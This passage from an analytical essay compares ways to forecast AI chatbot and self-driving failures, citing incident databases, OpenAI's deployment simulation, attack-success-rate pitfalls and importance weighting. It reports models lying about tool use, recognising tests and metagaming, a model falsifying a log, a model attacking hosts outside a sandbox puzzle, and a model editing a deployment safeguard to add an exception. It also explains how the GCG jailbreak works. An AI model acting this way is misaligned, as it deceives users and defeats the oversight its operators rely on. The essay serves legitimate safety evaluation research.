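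Misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of the cases. The next most common problems, at roughly a tenth each, were replies that didn't fit the conversation and users who pushed the chatbot outside its instructions. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. Most of the recorded failures were therefore unprovoked, and a tester who tried only hostile prompts would not have recreated the conditions in which they occurred.

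Some of the triggers were very simple. When a user asked Meta's BlenderBot "Who is a terrorist?", it named a Dutch politician, then correctly described her career when asked who she was. A prediction that chatbots would make things up would have been right about the broad type of failure, but would not have named the condition that triggers it. A warning that the chatbot would accuse real people of crimes when a question invited it to name someone would have been specific enough. *RealHarm* does not record whether anyone had published such a warning.

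Le Jeune and colleagues instead tested whether *guardrails*, programs that screen a chatbot's messages, would have flagged the conversations. They also wrote a corrected version of each one, in which the chatbot behaves properly, to see how often the guardrails raised a false alarm. These are some of the results:

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
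|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, given a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

(The percentages that the paper labels as false positive rates are the shares of each system's alarms that were false, so the counts are easier to compare.)

LLM Guard flagged three-quarters of the harmful conversations but also half of the corrected ones. Most guardrails could not check facts, a serious limitation when the most common problem is false information. Several also evaluated messages one at a time, so they could miss problems that built up over a conversation.

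GPT-4o's result looks much better, and general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic also caught at least 75%. But these results are subject to hindsight bias. Le Jeune and colleagues based the list of hazards on these same incidents, so the models were checking for kinds of failure already known to have occurred. The models' training data may also have included famous cases, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. A fairer test would use conversations that took place after the models' training ended and a list of hazards written before the incidents.

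The low scores are biased in the other direction, against the guardrails. When a guardrail blocks a harmful reply, the user usually has nothing to post, so the public record consists largely of failures that got past whatever protection was in place. A guardrail that misses most of these may still stop many others. Le Jeune and colleagues themselves warn against treating *RealHarm* as a quantitative benchmark. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

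### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database is the largest source for *RealHarm* and many similar studies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, explains that the database's editors count as an incident "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. They had catalogued more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 news stories and other reports when the paper was written. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), the journalist Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October.

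Those increases can't be converted into failure rates because nobody knows how many times people used the systems. If recorded incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, recorded incidents per use fall by 25%. Much of the recent growth also comes from deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes made to deceive people, where the AI does what its user intended. Booth writes that reports of malicious use, mainly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022.

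The count also depends on journalists and editors. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media attention, and that reporters cover only some incidents, not all of which reach the database. The AI Incident Database's website credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and anonymous contributors, next on the list, with 156. If he added fewer incidents, the count might fall even if AI had not become safer.

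Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one per family. Either choice is defensible, but the two would produce very different yearly totals.

Official records have some of the same gaps. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but a taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may leave no crash report, and a news story prompted the school bus investigation. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. A city without such cameras could have just as many violations but record far fewer. Even crashes may be under-reported, since NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-counting of those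 in poor visibility.

Sometimes the missing denominator can be roughly estimated. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, that is one citation per about 1,200 to 5,250 encounters. The true failure rate could lie outside that range, because police don't cite every violation, and an "encounter" may include passing a bus with no lights flashing.

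The data for Tesla are even more limited. NHTSA (2026) estimates that its current investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, but dividing nine crashes by that number would be meaningless because many of those cars may rarely use FSD, and few of their miles will be in thick fog or low sun. In July 2026 the agency was still asking Tesla how many miles its cars had driven in each mode.

It is harder to find out what caused incidents than to count them. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of self-driving accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Only 188 of the more than 750 incidents had been classified under a scheme for analysing causes, and that scheme includes labels for causes that are only likely or possible. For most of the other incidents, a tester who had correctly predicted why a system would fail would have no way to show it.

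## Do adversarially chosen prompts forecast a language model's behaviour after release?

A company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample of its conversations and count the failures, which readers of incident reports cannot do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers used such counts to compare two ways of forecasting how new versions of ChatGPT would behave. One started from a random sample of what users had written. The other used user prompts that OpenAI had kept because earlier models misbehaved on them.

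### Replaying real conversations

The random-sample method, *deployment simulation*, works as follows:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model, X, write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write grading instructions for any that matter.
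4. Have another language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to X's replies in real conversations.

The method estimates how often a new model will misbehave in a particular way in its own use by measuring how often it does so when answering an older model's users. This is close to Brunswik's representative design, since the test situations are a sample of the situations that matter. But the sample comes from the older model's users, who may ask a new model for different things.

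In the main test, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished a task. After the release, they graded about 700,000 conversations. They also worked out what the method would have forecast for earlier models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

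### Real prompts that had caused trouble

OpenAI calls the other set Challenging Prompts. Like the unedited photographs in ImageNet-A, these prompts are natural content chosen adversarially. Both methods in the study therefore use natural content and differ mainly in how the researchers chose it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a newer model, describes the current version of these tests as deliberately difficult and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. To turn hard-prompt results into a forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour,

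log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of hard prompts that a model answered unsafely and q is the rate of that misbehaviour in real use. They had three earlier models to fit it to. Three points say little about whether a line with two adjustable constants is the right shape.

The set also covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of disallowed content. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether adversarially chosen prompts could have forecast lying or false claims of having finished work.

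### More common or less common?

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Three releases and nine categories give 27 comparisons:

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The gap in the first row comes from five comparisons. Three concern extremism, where the share of unsafe answers to the hard prompts was 0.0% for every model, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts.

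The ties still reveal a weakness. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a set of prompts that no longer produces failures could not detect that increase.

In the other two comparisons, results on the hard prompts moved in the opposite direction from results in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such answers in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The same happened on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. A model can evidently get worse on the requests that used to cause problems while improving on the much larger number that did not.

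Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. For that release, the simulation's forecasts were right on all four large changes, while those from the hard prompts were right on two. Across all nine categories, however, each method was right on seven. The evidence favours the simulation's random sampling for forecasting large changes, but it is limited because only one release had blinded forecasts.

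### Forecasting the rate

Simulation has a clearer advantage for rates, because it measures them directly. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulation | GPT-5.4, hard prompts | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
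| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

Of the categories in the table, the hard prompts did worst at forecasting non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with illegal acts that involve no physical violence. GPT-5.4 gave almost no unsafe answers to those prompts, so the fitted line predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but it barely changed. The forecast for extremism was off by an even larger factor, at 0.1 per 100,000 against an actual rate of 4.6.

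Across 60 pairs of category and release, the simulated and actual rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others and a method that only separated common kinds from rare ones would score well. A method that made every rate ten times too low would also score well.

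A better question is whether the simulation beats assuming that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K failures they found in N replies:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The simulation had a better (lower) score than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The score weights common failures heavily. The simulation's biggest gain, on lying about tools, was almost exactly cancelled by its biggest loss, on fabricated facts.

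Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the other 9 categories, where rates changed less, it was closer in only 3. The first result is useful, but a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected for large changes. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change that much.

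The simulation's advantage over the hard prompts is also uncertain. In the forecasts registered before release, the simulation scored better in seven of nine categories, but the test gave p = 0.13. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. They later found an error that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. Correcting it left the simulation ahead in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047. They do not treat this last result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

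### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast in the table is for *calculator hacking*, a form of deception in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and detected the behaviour, so the audit would have exposed the problem before release.

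The calculator hacking case is good evidence that ordinary prompts can reveal a new type of failure. Nobody had to anticipate the behaviour to find it, and a collection of prompts on which older models misbehaved would not necessarily have included any that trigger it. But this is a single case, the researchers ran the audit in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. They calculate that it should have detected any new behaviour occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

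Knowing the type of failure did not help forecast its rate. The simulation implied that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulator. The error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

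The first factor on the right measures the effect of using the old model's conversations, and the second measures the difference between the simulator and the real product. That difference caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the difference came from the software they used to generate replies, which was not the same as ChatGPT's own and which they have since changed. The system around the model mattered a great deal here, as it did with the cars, which most printed stickers did not affect.

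Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things as they go. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, the researchers instead had another language model simulate the response to each command, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the conversation and code, the figure was 11.6%.

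### Whose conversations?

The forecasts cover only some ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's employees, other companies' software that calls the models, and any conversation with an attached file. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before replying. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, so the true rates across all users could differ.

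The rates also depend on the grader. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast will match the outcome, but both will be half the true figure.

Outsiders cannot repeat the study because they have no access to the private conversations. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older models in return for sharing their chats. They had each new model rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats. From the results, they correctly identified which model would do better in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data.

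In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on these chats at roughly the rate seen in real use, which is surprising given that they date from 2023. Prediction errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, which people rarely gave a chatbot at that time.

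Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies to prompts from WildChat, a sample of everyday chats. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, artificial scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

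Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to explain this. Everyday chats may reflect a general quality that also governs behaviour in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which could account for much of the agreement. Nobody compared either ranking with failures in the other companies' products.

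### Tests that models recognise

Orne's worry about demand characteristics, that subjects behave differently once they guess what an experiment is for, turns out to apply to language models. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test. Separately, they checked how often the model's own reasoning had turned to how it would be graded or overseen, which they call *metagaming*:

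| Material | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour ("scheming") | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the score ("reward hacking") | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Models seem to have recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The AIME row shows that a model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while working.

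The hard prompts probably forecast badly because of how OpenAI selected them. This comparison does not explain their poor forecasts, because it did not include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts are also real user messages, so they may look as ordinary to a model as the random sample does.

The near-match between real and simulated conversations also came from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this switch may leave traces. Every model tested judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. Rewriting up to the last nine messages did not remove such differences. The paper recommends using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

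Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

OpenAI's newer models raise the same concern. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Either the simulation seems less realistic to Astra, or Astra mentions the possibility of a test more readily. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at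 one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for this reason.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security puzzles in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the puzzle in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

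Researchers mostly detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, which may be incomplete. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity. In March 2026, OpenAI described a test in which o3, an older model, could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model was behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing the metagaming down.

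### Comparing attack success rates

Many published forecasts about language models are based on a cruder number, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that testers get a model to fulfil. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and accurately measured.

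One of their examples involves GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters which, added to a request, makes the model comply. An earlier study reported that GCG succeeded 31% of the time against a Llama 2 model, while a rival method that only varied the settings for generating text succeeded 89% of the time. But GCG got one reply per request. The rival got 392, and success depended on the most promising of them. If a request works just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

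1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues took unaltered requests from another study and sent each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness turned up. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Many published attacks on that model had scored below 60%.

A flawed judge can also create a difference where there is none. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

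t × a + f × (1 − a).

A judge can be right 80% of the time for each of two models that both give in half the time, and still make one look safer. If it correctly flags 90% of the cases where the first model gives in (t = 0.90) and wrongly flags 30% of the cases where it doesn't (f = 0.30), that model's measured rate is 60%. If t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second model, its measured rate is 46%.

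The requests themselves may be badly chosen. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering it is harmless, but the answer counts as a successful attack.

A comparison between models that meets these conditions is fair, but only for the attacks tested. OpenAI gave successive models the same kind of hard prompts and recalculated GPT-5's results after changing its graders. The rates for violent wrongdoing on these prompts still moved in the opposite direction from the rates in real use.

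Attacks that compute a string of characters, such as GCG, are the closest thing in text to pixel-level perturbations, and Williams and colleagues did not include any. Their results can therefore show whether a random sample of natural prompts forecasts better than an adversarial selection of them, but not whether either forecasts better than a computed attack.

### Failures too rare to sample

People who write hard prompts can fairly say that forecasting everyday failure rates was never their main purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attackers' findings often serve as an "existence proof" that a system can do something undesirable, without indicating how often it does. OpenAI still considers adversarial tests necessary, because its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

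Even if a random sample of a million conversations contains no disastrous failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Testers can oversample risky conversations and correct for it, but they have to know which ones are risky.

This defence is reasonable, but the study does not test it, and it remains an open question whether hard prompts predict rare disasters. All 20 categories were common enough to count, and a failure too rare to appear in the forecast would be nearly as hard to find in 700,000 conversations after release.

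A clean result on a targeted test also doesn't rule out the same type of failure elsewhere. In one OpenAI test, a safety monitor had just blocked a command. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs. But in the simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a safeguard allowed software to go live only from the main, reviewed version of the code. Astra edited the safeguard's script to add an exception, then tried to use it.

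## How can adversarial findings be turned into a failure rate?

A tester who looks for failures encounters difficult situations far more often than users do, so the share of tests that fail is usually much too high to use as a forecast. If the tester knows how much more often each situation came up in testing than in use, they can correct the figure with simple arithmetic, a method called *importance weighting*. Engineers have used it to estimate crash rates from simulations in which some of the other drivers are deliberately dangerous.

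### Weighting each test

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in use, q(x) the probability that the tester picks it, and f(x) the chance that the model fails in it. The failure rate in use is

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x).

The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the situations the tester picked, with each failure multiplied by a weight, p(x)/q(x). A situation that is ten times as common in testing as in use gets a weight of 0.1. (In OpenAI's deployment simulation, which samples real conversations at random, p and q are roughly equal and no weights are needed.)

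Here is an invented case, with one rare scene that the tester has deliberately made common:

| | Rare scene | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests, q | 20% | 80% |
| Share of use, p | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.0005 | 1.25 |
| Chance of failure, f | 30% | 0.001% |
| Adds to the raw test rate | 6% | 0.0008% |
| Adds to the rate in use | 0.003% | 0.001% |

The raw failure rate in the test is about 6%, which is 1,500 times the rate in use of about 0.004%. The tester was still right to look at the rare scene, because it causes three-quarters of the failures in use even though it makes up only one in 10,000 scenes.

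To estimate a low failure rate by random sampling to within 30% of its true value, with 90% confidence, a tester needs about 30 failures. At a failure rate of 0.004%, finding that many would take about 750,000 scenes. With 10,000 tests split as in the table, the tester would see the rare scene 2,000 times and could measure its 30% failure rate to within about two percentage points.

The same 10,000 tests provide almost no information about the ordinary scenes, because the expected number of failures in the 8,000 ordinary tests is only 0.08. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a buyer gets only one estimate, and it would usually be 0.003%, a quarter too low. About one time in 13, the tests would include an ordinary failure and the estimate would rise to roughly 0.016%, four times the true rate.

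### Findings that have no usable weight

A pixel-level perturbation has neither a p nor a q. A program calculated it from the model under test, so it is not a random sample from any population. In ordinary use, the chance that a camera produces that exact pattern is zero or too small to measure. Even an attack that succeeds every time therefore adds nothing to an estimate of unprovoked failures.

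People can recognise "cow on sand" as a category and count how often it occurs, even though nobody will ever take exactly the same picture of a cow on a beach again. A tester could do something similar with small pixel changes by counting how often a camera produces sensor noise of a given strength. In the formula, f would then be the error rate in random noise, as Ford and colleagues measured it, not the attack's success rate. For provoked failures, p would be the share of inputs that attackers alter with small pixel changes, which nobody has measured.

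Testers can weight a failure on natural content only if they can estimate how often that kind of content appears. The earlier estimate for horseshoe kidneys worked because doctors know roughly how common they are, but nobody has a comparable figure for cats on photocopiers. If a tester looked through 100,000 random office photographs and found none, the true share would probably be below 3 in 100,000, so such images could add at most about 0.003 percentage points to the error rate. This is only an upper limit, but it may be low enough to justify ignoring the problem.

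The tester also needs a fair estimate of f. A search can suggest the category, but the tester then has to collect new examples of it at random and count the model's failures on them. Neither Casper and colleagues' ten best pictures of cats nor a filtered set such as ImageNet-A can be used for this estimate.

### Dangerous drivers in ordinary traffic

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built the weights into the test itself. They began with recordings of everyday highway driving and counted how often drivers in each situation accelerated, braked or changed lanes. Simulated vehicles that follow these frequencies make up the natural traffic, p. The researchers then changed a few manoeuvres to make crashes more likely. In each simulated second, the program works as follows:

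1. For every nearby vehicle, take each possible manoeuvre and multiply how often real drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test.
2. Add up these products for each vehicle and pick the one with the highest total. If every total is zero, leave the traffic alone.
3. Choose that vehicle's manoeuvre from a mixture of the natural frequencies and the dangerous options, and record the weight p/q for the choice. All other vehicles drive naturally.
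4. If the test ends in a crash, multiply the crash by all the weights recorded on the way.

Suppose a driver in a certain position cuts in once in 10,000 times, and the simulator makes it happen half the time. A crash that follows gets a weight of 0.0002. If the crash also required a second manoeuvre of the same kind, the weight falls to 0.00000004.

The weights multiply, so changing many manoeuvres would make the weights vary so much that a handful of tests would dominate the estimate. The program therefore made adversarial changes to only about six manoeuvres per mile, or 1.5% to 1.7% of those made near the car. This approach suits crashes because few of them involve many vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

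The testers don't need to know how the car's software works, because step 1 uses a stand-in driving model to estimate the chance of a crash. A poor stand-in slows the tests but does not bias the result, as long as q is above zero wherever a crash could happen in natural traffic. The mixture in step 3 ensures this.

In a second study, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network that learned how often to make the dangerous move. Most moments on a road contain no danger and teach the network nothing, so they removed those moments from its training. The table shows how many tests each method needed for an estimate within 30%:

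| Test | Natural traffic | With adversarial manoeuvres | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, car following standard driving formulas | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, highway, car trained by trial and error | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
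| 2023, real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Without weighting, the adversarial tests would greatly overstate the crash rate. In the 2021 study, the second car crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, nearly 300,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the margin of error, overall and for each of five types of crash. For the 2023 study, the researchers ran about 234 million tests in natural traffic as a check. The crash rate was 0.3% with adversarial manoeuvres and about 1.6 in ten million in natural traffic. The weighted figures again matched the natural ones, including those for crash severity and near misses.

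In the 2023 study, the finished test underestimated the crash rate when the researchers trained the network in a more usual way, on data from its own current behaviour. They found this by comparing the result with the natural simulation. They couldn't make the same check for the real car, because nobody could drive it through 25 million tests. The margin of error for those 156 tests is calculated from their results alone, so it cannot allow for a kind of crash that never happened in them.

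### Were the estimates compared with crashes on public roads?

Neither study made that comparison. Both checked the weighted estimates against natural traffic in a simulator, which is good evidence that the weighting works but doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. The real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on closed tracks among virtual vehicles. The 2021 study's traffic came from recordings made in daylight on dry highways, and neither study varied the weather. Neither estimate could have included crashes in glare or dust, like those that led to the investigation of Tesla.

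A follow-up from the same group came closer to real crash records. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated human drivers who sometimes fail to notice other vehicles or traffic lights. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. But the researchers had adjusted the simulated lapses of attention to fit those records, so the simulated rate is not an independent forecast.

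Liu and colleagues then put a newer version of Autoware into this traffic and estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They did not compare this estimate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so it could not make perception errors, and they left out runs in which the car got stuck. The tests revealed a fault in which the car tried to replan its path at a small roundabout and stopped permanently. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

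The new figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If natural traffic would have taken 21 million tests on the urban track, the 2023 estimate must have been around 1.4 crashes per million tests. The difference in distance between a test and a mile can hardly explain a gap of about 2,000 times. Both the software and the simulated traffic had changed, and nobody can say how much each contributed without crash data from the road.

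### Forecasting from the queries that came closest

Language models offer another way to estimate rare failures, because they can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer today may have one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

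1. Draw a random sample of queries, such as 1,000.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability P of each, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model.
3. Convert each P to a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share.
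5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, say, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

As a simplified example, suppose a tester fits the line to two points. The top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third between these points, from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The tester can make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

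The line also gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level and the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each, used between 100 and 1,000 as the test, and treated others as the deployment. These are the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale, next to those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

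| Forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger level | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

A minority of very bad misses must account for much of the factor of 50, since 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety forecast. Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by a factor of only about 1.5.

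The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger batch of queries from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from one distribution and that users don't change their requests in response to the model's answers. They never forecast for a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test, and they acknowledge that fitting the line to only ten scores makes it sensitive to chance.

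A set of hard prompts violates the first assumption, but testers can sometimes correct for this. If they tried 100,000 random queries and kept the 1,000 most troublesome, the ten highest scores are the top 0.01% of all queries tried, not the top 1%. Testers who recorded how many queries they discarded can place the points correctly on the line, but published sets of failures seldom include that number.

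### Weighting a model's answers

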